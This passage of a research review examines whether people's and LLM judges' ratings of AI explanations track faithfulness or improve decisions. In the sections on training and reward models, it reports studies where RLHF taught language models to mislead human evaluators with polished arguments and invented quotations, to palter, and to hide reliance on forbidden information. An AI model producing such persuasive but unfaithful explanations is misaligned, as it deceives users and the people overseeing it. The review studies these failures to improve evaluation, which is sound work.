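Counting how often people accept an AI's answers does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets half of them right. With one explanation, people accept 40 of the 50 right answers and 20 of the 50 wrong ones. With another, they accept 45 right answers and 35 wrong ones. People accept more answers with the second explanation and would probably give it higher trust ratings, but they judge only 60 of the 100 answers correctly with it, compared with 70 with the first.

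Researchers call accepting wrong answers overreliance. It can result from too much trust, but Sun notes that it may also happen because people make mistakes or want to avoid responsibility for a decision.

Some studies have people answer first, then see the AI's answer and change their own if they wish. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this design, which Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, apply to doctors:

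relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = own answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Ideally, both measures would be 100%. Someone who always defers to the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Both leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whose judgement the person followed.

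### Preferring one system and catching more errors with another

Before LLM explanations were common, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared ratings with decisions in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants saw photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgment of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants saw two kinds of explanation, one showing four similar meals and the other listing the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

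In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision, as in forward simulation. In the other, 102 people made their own decision about the fat, 65 of them with explanations.

| | Predicting the AI: similar meals | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: similar meals | Own decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
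| Correct when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients, but they caught more errors from the AI that showed similar meals. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both (78% with similar meals and 81% with ingredients). Weighting the results by how often the AI was right or wrong gives overall scores of about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredients. People's preference was therefore a poor guide to which AI helped them catch errors, but a designer who followed it would have lost almost no overall accuracy.

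However, ratings and performance were both higher with explanations than without them. People who saw explanations reported more trust, helpfulness and understanding than the 19 who saw only recommendations, and made correct decisions more often (74% compared with 68%). The analysis appears to treat every answer as independent, so the difference in performance is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests.

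The prediction task would also have misled a designer, because it reversed people's preferences and showed no difference in how they coped with the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting an AI forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can skip them. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which also demands attention, 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. The tasks also differed in that only the people predicting the AI knew the true fat content. The researchers got the same main results when they repeated both experiments. Still, one food task with two kinds of explanation shows that prediction results can fail to carry over to decisions, but not how often this happens.

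The same paper describes a more worrying result from Lakkaraju and Bastani, whose participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when truthful explanations revealed the bias.

### Professional fraud analysts

Specialists doing their usual work might use explanations better than online participants judging photographs of food. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had three professional fraud analysts review real online purchases that a model had found hard to classify. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 purchases in each condition, first with only the transaction data, then with the model's risk score, and then with the score and one of several feature attributions.

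The main measure of performance was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. For purchases of equal value, a missed fraud counted nearly four times as much as a blocked honest customer.

| What analysts saw | Sure of their decision | Rated information as high quality | Revenue lost | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12% | 43% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 24% | 54% | 8.9% | 51 |
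| Score and TreeSHAP | 27% | 64% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 36% | 68% | 11.6% | 58 |

LIME got the highest ratings on both questions, but the analysts lost the most revenue with it. None of the explanations significantly changed the losses, and they generally slowed the analysts down.

In two further conditions, the explanations named random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts rated this information much lower, so they could evidently recognise a bad explanation. But their performance hardly changed, so their ratings did not predict how well they performed.

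The participants saw the conditions in a fixed order, so some of the increase in confidence may have come from practice. But practice cannot explain why confidence fell again with the random and irrelevant explanations, which came last. The study could also have missed a real effect on performance, because only about 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, or roughly 75 per condition. With so few frauds, a 10-point difference in the share caught would have a 95% interval of about 16 points either way.

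An earlier study with the same analysts had found that explanations improved accuracy, but it used an artificial mix of half fraudulent and half honest purchases and treated all errors as equally costly. In the later study, adding the risk score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% but hardly reduced lost revenue, so even a decision with a right answer is a good criterion only if the scoring reflects what errors cost.

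### Justifications for hard exam questions

LLMs can write a persuasive case for a wrong answer, which a list of features can't do. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants were high school graduates, who could follow the problems but probably not solve them. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

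Five groups of 25 people saw different material. One saw only the answer, one saw R1's full reasoning trace, and one saw a summary of the trace. A fourth group saw a one-sided argument that the answer was correct, and a fifth saw a two-sided text with arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided texts from the problem and the answer, and had to argue for wrong answers as well as right ones.

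After each judgement, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| Material | Rated helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | not asked | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
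| One-sided justification | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided text | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The helpfulness question was about how R1 had reached its answer, and V3 had no information about that. Participants nevertheless found V3's one-sided justifications the most helpful and R1's own traces the least. Nobody measured how faithful the traces were, and people may have disliked them for being long and repetitive. But a researcher who used these ratings to find the best account of R1's process would have chosen V3's justifications.

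The paper's data don't fully support its abstract's claim that traces and post-hoc explanations increase acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness". In its table, people who saw traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly as many of the wrong ones. One-sided justifications raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −10 to 18 points.

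Palod and colleagues also say that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their figures, false trust was highest without an explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. They suggest that people who saw only the answer had no way to tell whether it was correct.

The regression analyses compare every other group with the group that saw two-sided text. People with the two-sided text made more correct judgements than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than people with one-sided justifications (p = 0.017). These were two of 15 comparisons with the two-sided group. In a simpler comparison, the advantage over seeing only the answer was 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. None of the tests compares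 traces, summaries or one-sided justifications with the answer alone.

The paper also describes the two-sided text as the only one that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, people with traces made just as many correct judgements. People with the two-sided text accepted both right and wrong answers about 7 points less often than people with traces, so the arguments against may have made them more cautious without making them better judges. That caution could still be useful where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

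Helpfulness ratings could also be useful if people gave them mainly when the answer was right. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The published percentages also imply how often R1 was right in each case. Across all four kinds of text, it was right about 52% of the time when people found the text helpful and 45% when they did not. The interval for this difference runs from about 0 to 15 points, so the ratings contained little information about correctness. (The direction of influence is unclear, because participants had already judged the answer when they rated the text. Someone who had just rejected it might have been reluctant to call the reasoning helpful.)

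People's knowledge seemed to matter too. Those who said they knew how to solve a problem judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation, and none of the texts improved on that. Those who said they could not solve it judged 46.7% correctly with the answer alone and 51.2% to 58.9% with a text, and they did best with traces. Some of these subgroups were small, so the differences between texts may be due to chance.

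### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person answered eight questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta, which was right on four. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both right and wrong answers.

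Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether Theta offered good justification for its answer.

| Theta's response included | Justification: right answers | Justification: wrong answers | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.58 | 2.81 | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 5.52 | 5.51 | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 4.45 | 3.90 | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 5.99 | 5.44 | 79.9% | 76.9% |

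(People often accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

When people saw only an explanation, they rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51. The ratings measured how well Theta argued for an answer, regardless of whether the answer was true. When sources were available, right answers scored about half a point higher than wrong ones.

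People also gave higher ratings to the less useful kind of help. They rated explanations alone at about 5.5 and sources alone at about 4.2, averaged over right and wrong answers. Their final answers were correct 47.7% of the time with explanations and 52.6% with sources.

This advantage for sources depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people accepted answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get 72.1% correct with explanations and 69.2% with sources. The two would be equally useful if the AI were right about 75% of the time. A decision study's ranking of explanations may therefore not apply to a more accurateAI, especially since people may also accept more or fewer of its answers.

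Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers can find such contradictions in the text itself, as they did in Park and colleagues' experiment. Yet people accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. They rated the justification 5.13 and 5.59 respectively, both well above the middle of the scale. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so differences between questions may account for part of the effect.

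Sources helped most when people opened them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. Among people who opened a source, ratings of justification averaged 5.04 for right answers and 4.08 for wrong ones. Among those who did not, the averages were 5.29 and 4.87. The gap between right and wrong answers was about twice as large among people who opened a source. But people chose whether to open one, and those who did may have been more careful readers in general.

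Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean support for an answer, whether or not it describes how the LLM reached that answer. Users may not make this distinction. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and 9 of them thought its responses described its process at least somewhat faithfully, especially when it cited sources or worked through a problem step by step. Three others firmly rejected the idea, and one said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". So when a study asks people to rate an explanation, some may rate the argument for the answer, while others rate what they believe is a report of how the model worked.

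### Confidence, length and added information

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants for the probability that an LLM's answer was right, rather than whether the response was well justified. The participants read questions with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models.

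Researchers can check such estimates for calibration and for discrimination, which is whether people give higher estimates to right answers than to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions, so a person who said "55%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not discriminate.

People overestimated the LLMs' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A researcher who measured explanation quality by readers' confidence would therefore have rated longer explanations higher.

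In a second experiment, the researchers had the LLMs write short, medium and long explanations that opened with wording of low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal probability for its answer, people's estimates were better calibrated and people could better tell right answers from wrong ones. This fits the earlier derivation that readers can judge a hidden property only through visible features that vary with it. The matched wording showed readers how confident the model was, which the ordinary explanations had not done.

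Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, also gave readers extra information, this time about answers that an LLM writes from retrieved documents. They paired responses to the same query, one based on relevant passages and the other on narrower passages or on the LLM's memory alone. Twenty-one crowdworkers made 300 comparisons, first without explanations and then with truthful ones that revealed the weaker response's shortcomings, for example by stating that it had "no traceable origin". The workers trusted the better response more in 84 comparisons before seeing the explanations and in 165 afterwards.

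The increase is unsurprising because the explanations practically identified the weaker response. Even so, people did not favour the better response in the other 135 comparisons. Their comments suggest that some preferred clearer or more practical answers. Six workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result depends heavily on their judgments. "Better" meant better supported or more complete, so the weaker response was not necessarily false.

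### Physicians and cited evidence

Doctors can check an explanation against their own medical knowledge, but this does not always protect them from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a work on LLMs as a source of second opinions, describes two relevant studies. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

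Chanda and colleagues collected ratings and decisions from the same doctors. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, then saw an answer from an LLM system called CORA alongside passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

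The ratings helped distinguish CORA's correct answers from its wrong ones. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where the majority found at least one supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others. The physicians were asked to ignore whether they thought the answer was correct, but they had already answered the question themselves. They may have been more likely to see support for answers they agreed with, so this difference may partly reflect their medical knowledge.

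The picture is less favourable when CORA was wrong.

| Physician's rating of the passages | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw support for a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct answer. The paper says that perceived support "weakens resistance to incorrect advice", but the researchers did not assign support at random. A physician who was already unsure might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her answer. The 34.8% figure also comes from only 23 decisions, with a 95% interval from 17% to 53%.

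Trusting the rating may still have been a good strategy, despite the low figure. The first row contains 144 cases in which either CORA or the physician was right, but not both, and CORA was right in 121 of them. The physicians switched in only some of these cases and ended up with the right answer in 101. If they had switched every time they saw support, they would have had 20 more right answers overall, but they would have given up all 23 of their own right answers instead of 15. Whether that would have been better depends on how much worse it is to abandon a correct diagnosis than to miss a chance to correct a wrong one.

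## Ratings as a training target and as a standard for automated judges

Researchers have used ratings to describe existing explanations, but developers also use them to decide which explanations people will see. A company can have an LLM write several explanations of a decision and show the one with the highest predicted rating, or it can train the LLM on people's preferences. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the LLM's outputs, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training then adjusts the LLM to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

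A measure only loosely related to faithfulness causes more trouble in this role, because both methods favour anything that raises the rating. In the film study, for example, longer texts got higher ratings, and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment they made readers more confident. Training can make an explanation longer, more polished and more confidently worded without making it more faithful.

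### How selection weakens a measure

Suppose the rating of an explanation is

r = f + p

where f is the part that rises with faithfulness, through signs that readers can see, and p is the part that comes from persuasive writing. Let the average rating be 3.5, and let f and p vary independently along bell curves with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4 points. Ratings then correlate with f at 0.2/√(0.2² + 0.4²), or about 0.45. Because f accounts for a fifth of the variance in ratings, it also accounts, on average, for a fifth of a top-rated explanation's advantage over the rest.

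| The developer shows | Average rating | Gain from f | Gain from p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random explanation | 3.50 | 0 | 0 |
| The top-rated of 4 | 3.96 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| The top-rated of 16 | 4.29 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| The top-rated of 100 | 4.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

Selecting explanations by rating improves faithfulness here, so a weak measure is better than none. But a developer who picks the highest-rated of 16 explanations and treats the whole 0.79-point rise in ratings as a gain in faithfulness overstates that gain fivefold. Ratings also become less useful as selection continues, because they vary less among the top-rated explanations. Within the top-rated tenth, their correlation with f is only about 0.20, by the earlier formula for restricted ranges.

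Training can do more damage, because it changes the explanations instead of choosing among them. In the earlier example of 200 rejected applications, 70 of the 100 explanations with the higher-rated wording, "too little experience", were faithful, as were 30 of the 100 vague ones. Suppose the developer trains the system for high ratings, and it then writes "too little experience" every time. The average rating rises from 3.65 to 4.2. Suppose also that only 10 of the 30 faithful vague explanations were for decisions about experience, and the other 20 were for decisions about something else, such as a missing licence. The new wording is then faithful in 80 cases, down from 100. Raising the ratings made the explanations less faithful, even though ratings and faithfulness correlated at 0.40 before training.

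### A leaderboard for explanations

Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect in HotpotQA, a real competition for systems that answer questions from parts of ten Wikipedia articles and pick out the sentences that support their answers. Its leaderboard ranks systems by how closely their answers and supporting sentences overlap with ones that people marked in advance. Developers tuned their systems to this score. To check it, Schuff and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers rate ten of the submitted systems and five artificial ones, with five people per system.

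Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. When the researchers moved a 12-month window across three years of submissions, the leaderboard score's correlations with ratings fell from moderately positive to weak and even negative. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. They may be right, but ten systems spread over three years leave very few in each window, so the correlations are unstable. The later systems may also have had more similar scores, which would weaken the correlations even if nobody had tuned a system to the leaderboard score.

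The marked sentences themselves, which get a perfect overlap score by definition, ranked about halfway down for usability. People found them slightly less usable than the output of an artificial system that gave every available sentence as its explanation. Schuff and colleagues assumed that the explanations were faithful, so their results concern the link between an optimised score and ratings. They recommend reporting several scores, because improving one often lowers another.

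### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained LLMs with human approval as the target. In one task, an LLM read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the other task, an LLM wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The LLMs were small and based on Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder.

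Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two replies. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
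|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs after training, but barely more of them were correct. The last column covers only questions that the LLM got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in approval there cannot come from a different mix of questions.

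Before training, the LLM's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics looked authoritative. The programs became harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. Training had removed the visible flaws that helped people notice errors. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the LLMs for being correct, the LLMs became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

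In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found serious problems with the set-up. The reward models for the question task had never received the passage, and the LLM had received only its opening, which in more than 85% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The LLM therefore could not learn to answer those questions correctly, and the reward models could reward only arguments that sounded right. The 2024 paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, and that the 2024 paper does not mention the restriction.

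They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using the newer Llama 3.1, step-by-step reasoning and the full passage for both programs. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage accounts for most of the gain. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the new LLM's errors would have fooled people more often or less often. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and question only how much the 2024 results show about ordinary training.

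*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some later evidence that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80% of an LLM's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The screening model's "too little experience" comes close to paltering.

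### Rewarding explanations that hide their causes

Chandna and colleagues could fix the question task by giving the judge the passage. Faithfulness has no such simple fix, because a rater who sees only an explanation can't see how the model actually reached its answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) shows what can happen as a result. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. In a second task, it had to choose "he" or "she" for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, without relying on stereotypes. They measured how much the model relied on the forbidden information by removing it and checking how the answers changed.

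The researchers used off-the-shelf reward models in place of human raters. These models gave high scores to correct responses, but lower ones if the response admitted using the book's solution. The researchers then sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy in algebra rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

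With 254 test problems, that fall amounts to two or three responses. The advantage from having the solution available also shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points. In algebra, selection made the responses look much better but mostly left an existing problem in place. The pronoun task gives clearer evidence of harm. Stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the effect of mentioning the profession rose from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. When the researchers trained the LLM on the reward models' preferences, its reliance on the forbidden information increased in seven of eight comparisons, and admissions did not rise to match.

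### LLMs as judges

Besides reward models, researchers also use general-purpose LLMs to rate explanations, and usually validate these judges by their agreement with people. In *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024), five people rated each of 3,500 explanations of answers to common-sense questions on eight criteria, such as whether the explanation was well written, factual and informative. GPT-4o was the best judge overall, and its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the majority human rating. The highest correlation any judge reached on each criterion ranged from 0.54 for unnecessary information to 0.93 for whether the explanation contrasted the possible answers.

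These figures cannot show that GPT-4o recognises faithful explanations. People wrote 2,000 of the explanations, so those had no model to be faithful to. The criterion that Brassard and colleagues link to faithfulness concerns which answer the explanation supports. An explanation can fail it by supporting a different answer from the model's, but "too little experience" would pass because it supports a rejection.

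The human ratings also seem to reward polish. An LLM rewrote some of the crowdsourced explanations with instructions to improve only their fluency. In one collection, the polished versions had an average overall rating of 2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.38 for the originals. Their ratings for factual accuracy were also higher, at 0.78 compared with 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers polished only half as many explanations as they left in their original form, and the ones they chose may have been better to begin with. If polish caused the difference, an automated judge that agreed with these raters would make the same mistake.

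A judge's agreement with people puts only loose limits on its validity. If the judge's ratings correlate with human ratings at a, and human ratings correlate with faithfulness at b, then the judge's correlation with faithfulness lies between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.72 and b = 0.45, the judge's correlation with faithfulness can be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.94. If the judge's disagreements with people are unrelated to faithfulness, the correlation is ab, or 0.32. If the judge agreed perfectly with people, the correlation would be exactly b, the same as theirs. In either case, if b were near zero, like the link Chen and colleagues found between plausibility and simulation precision, the judge's correlation would be near zero too. The judges in Wardatzky and colleagues' film study also shared people's preference for longer texts.

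*XAI-ARENA* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate the output of SHAP, LIME and three other explanation methods on eight qualities, including faithfulness. To validate GPT-5.4's ratings, the study had 48 people rate explanations of predictions about whether a telephone customer would leave. Across four explanations and eight qualities, the average human and GPT-5.4 ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69.

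Some of this agreement comes from differences between the qualities being rated. If people and the LLM both give higher marks for clarity than for transparency, the overall correlation will be positive even if they disagree about which explanation is clearer. The correlations for individual qualities ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability. The correlation for faithfulness was 0.80, but with only four explanations, random rankings would produce one at least that high one time in six.

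The researchers also compared GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings with a test that removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. For SHAP and LIME, the correlation was −0.13, but it should be positive if the ratings are valid. The ratings correlated at 0.66 to 0.75 with stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, but a stable explanation can be consistently wrong. Fleischhauer and colleagues add that SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME, which may account for part of the link.

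The prompt told GPT-5.4 which method had produced each explanation, and the choice of method explained about 87% of the variation in its faithfulness ratings. It may therefore have rated the methods' reputations more than the individual explanations. (Removal tests have weaknesses of their own, since deleting features can create unrealistic inputs, so the −0.13 does not settle how faithful the explanations were.)

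A judge can also miss things that people notice. In Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, five LLMs wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated them. The LLMs were interpreting people's words, not explaining AI decisions, and "faithfulness" meant staying within the source text. When an interviewer said "oh my god, that's a lot", one LLM wrote that the interviewer was astonished. Trained human evaluators rated this interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly mentioned astonishment. People rated another interpretation, which repeated the topic of a remark, at 2.22, but the judge gave it full marks.

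The judge also gave 59 of 60 interpretations full marks for coherence, so that score could hardly separate good ones from bad. Its ranking of the five LLMs correlated with people's at 0.60, which is not statistically significant with only five models. But the judge and the people put the same two LLMs at the bottom. One of those two often stopped mid-sentence, a flaw a judge should be able to catch. Han and colleagues recommend using judges to screen out weak models before people assess the rest.

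### What judges do better

Automated judges are cheaper than human raters. GPT-5.4 produced 138,016 individual ratings for XAI-Arena. Each human participant gave 48 ratings, so collecting as many from people would take almost 2,900 participants and cost nearly £19,000 at the study's rate of pay.

Automated judges can also be less noisy than people. A single evaluator's ratings in the interview study had a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.55. If the true correlation with some outside standard were 0.45, the observed correlation would be about 0.32 for a rater with a reliability of 0.5 and 0.44 for a judge with a reliability of 0.95. Less noise makes it easier to detect whatever information ratings contain, but it does not remove a consistent preference for long or polished texts. In ACORN, a third person was still a better addition to a panel of two people than an LLM. The majority view of three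 people correlated at 0.89 with that of the full panel, compared with 0.83 for two people and an LLM.

Automated judges can also rate many attributes of the same text without getting tired. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) had three LLMs score step-by-step answers to mathematics and logic questions on 12 attributes. They then trained a program to predict from these scores which answer people had preferred, and used SHAP to see which attributes mattered most. They did this for two sets of questions, using scores from each LLM and from a group of three human annotators, which produced eight lists of the top five attributes. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were generally the strongest predictors, while faithfulness appeared in one of the eight lists.

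Separate scores can show a developer why people prefer one model. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4 on arithmetic accuracy and self-consistency, which a single preference score would not have shown. A developer can check the arithmetic independently. The faithfulness score is harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues asked whether the rationale was supported by "the model's actual computation or the provided evidence". The judges saw only the question and the rationale, so they could assess the evidence but not the computation. The three judges sometimes gave different results, and the researchers recommend using several judges and reporting each one's scores.

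Developers can, however, give an automated judge evidence about the computation. Ferreira and colleagues removed the solution or the profession from the prompt, checked whether the LLM's answer changed, and added the result to the reward model's input. The reward model could then penalise responses that didn't mention the LLM's use of the forbidden information, and the LLM produced fewer misleading explanations. The researchers knew in advance which information to remove, whereas someone testing the screening model would first have to suspect that it used the postcode.

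## How to test whether a rating is valid

Ferreira and colleagues planted the forbidden information themselves, so they could give their reward model evidence about the LLM's reasoning. Researchers can test people's ratings in a similar way, by setting up a case where they know the answer and checking whether the ratings match it. The answer they need to know depends on the claim they want to make.

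| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What ratings can do |
|---|---|---|
| People like the explanation | Ratings or choices from the intended users, compared with a placebic text | Provide the evidence |
| It is factually correct | A check of each statement against the input or a verified solution | Help, if the raters have the facts or the expertise |
| It is faithful | A comparison with a known rule, or with what happens when researchers change the input | Show whether readers notice unfaithful explanations |
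| People understand the model | Predictions of its outputs on new cases, compared with those of people who saw no explanation | Measure felt understanding, for comparison with the predictions |
| People decide better | Decisions with right answers, scored by what errors cost | Help explain why people used or ignored the explanation |

In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding. They argue that people who overestimate their understanding may rely on a system too much, while people who underestimate it may use the system too little.

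A rating that is easy to collect could still replace one of the harder tests if researchers had collected both at least once under similar conditions and shown that they agree.

### Several properties, several methods

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, start from the observation that any score depends partly on the property and partly on the method. A questionnaire score for faithfulness, for example, also reflects how readily people agree with statements. Researchers who measure one property by one method cannot separate the two influences. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend measuring several properties by several methods and correlating every measure with every other. Valid measures should meet four conditions:

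1. Measures of the same property by different methods correlate well above zero.
2. They correlate more strongly than measures that share neither property nor method.
3. They also correlate more strongly than measures of different properties by the same method.
4. The properties relate to each other in the same pattern under every method.

Ratings often fail tests of validity. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of each other's honesty, but the honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The word-association test was unreliable, but correcting for unreliability in both measures raises the 0.12 only to about 0.22. Campbell and Fiske say the results show "almost total invalidity".

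In an invented example of this method, researchers have 100 explanations from various job-screening models, and people rate each one for clarity and faithfulness. To test clarity, the researchers quiz other readers on the content of each explanation. To test faithfulness, they change the applications and rerun the models. In each cell, the number before the slash is a possible result if the ratings are valid, and the number after it is a possible result if they reflect a general impression.

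| | Clarity rating | Faithfulness rating | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness rating | 0.30 / 0.80 | | |
| Quiz (tests clarity) | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.15 / 0.40 | |
| Changed applications (test faithfulness) | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

When the ratings are valid, each correlates most strongly with the test of the same property, at 0.60 and 0.55. When they reflect a general impression, the two ratings correlate at 0.80, and the faithfulness rating has a closer link to the clarity quiz (0.40) than to the test of faithfulness (0.10). People are giving clear texts high marks for faithfulness. A researcher who had only the ratings would see the 0.80 and might report that clear explanations tend to be faithful. (Checking the fourth condition would take at least one more property, because two properties have only one correlation under each method.)

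Each explanation counts as one case here, whereas a matrix for understanding would use people as the cases.

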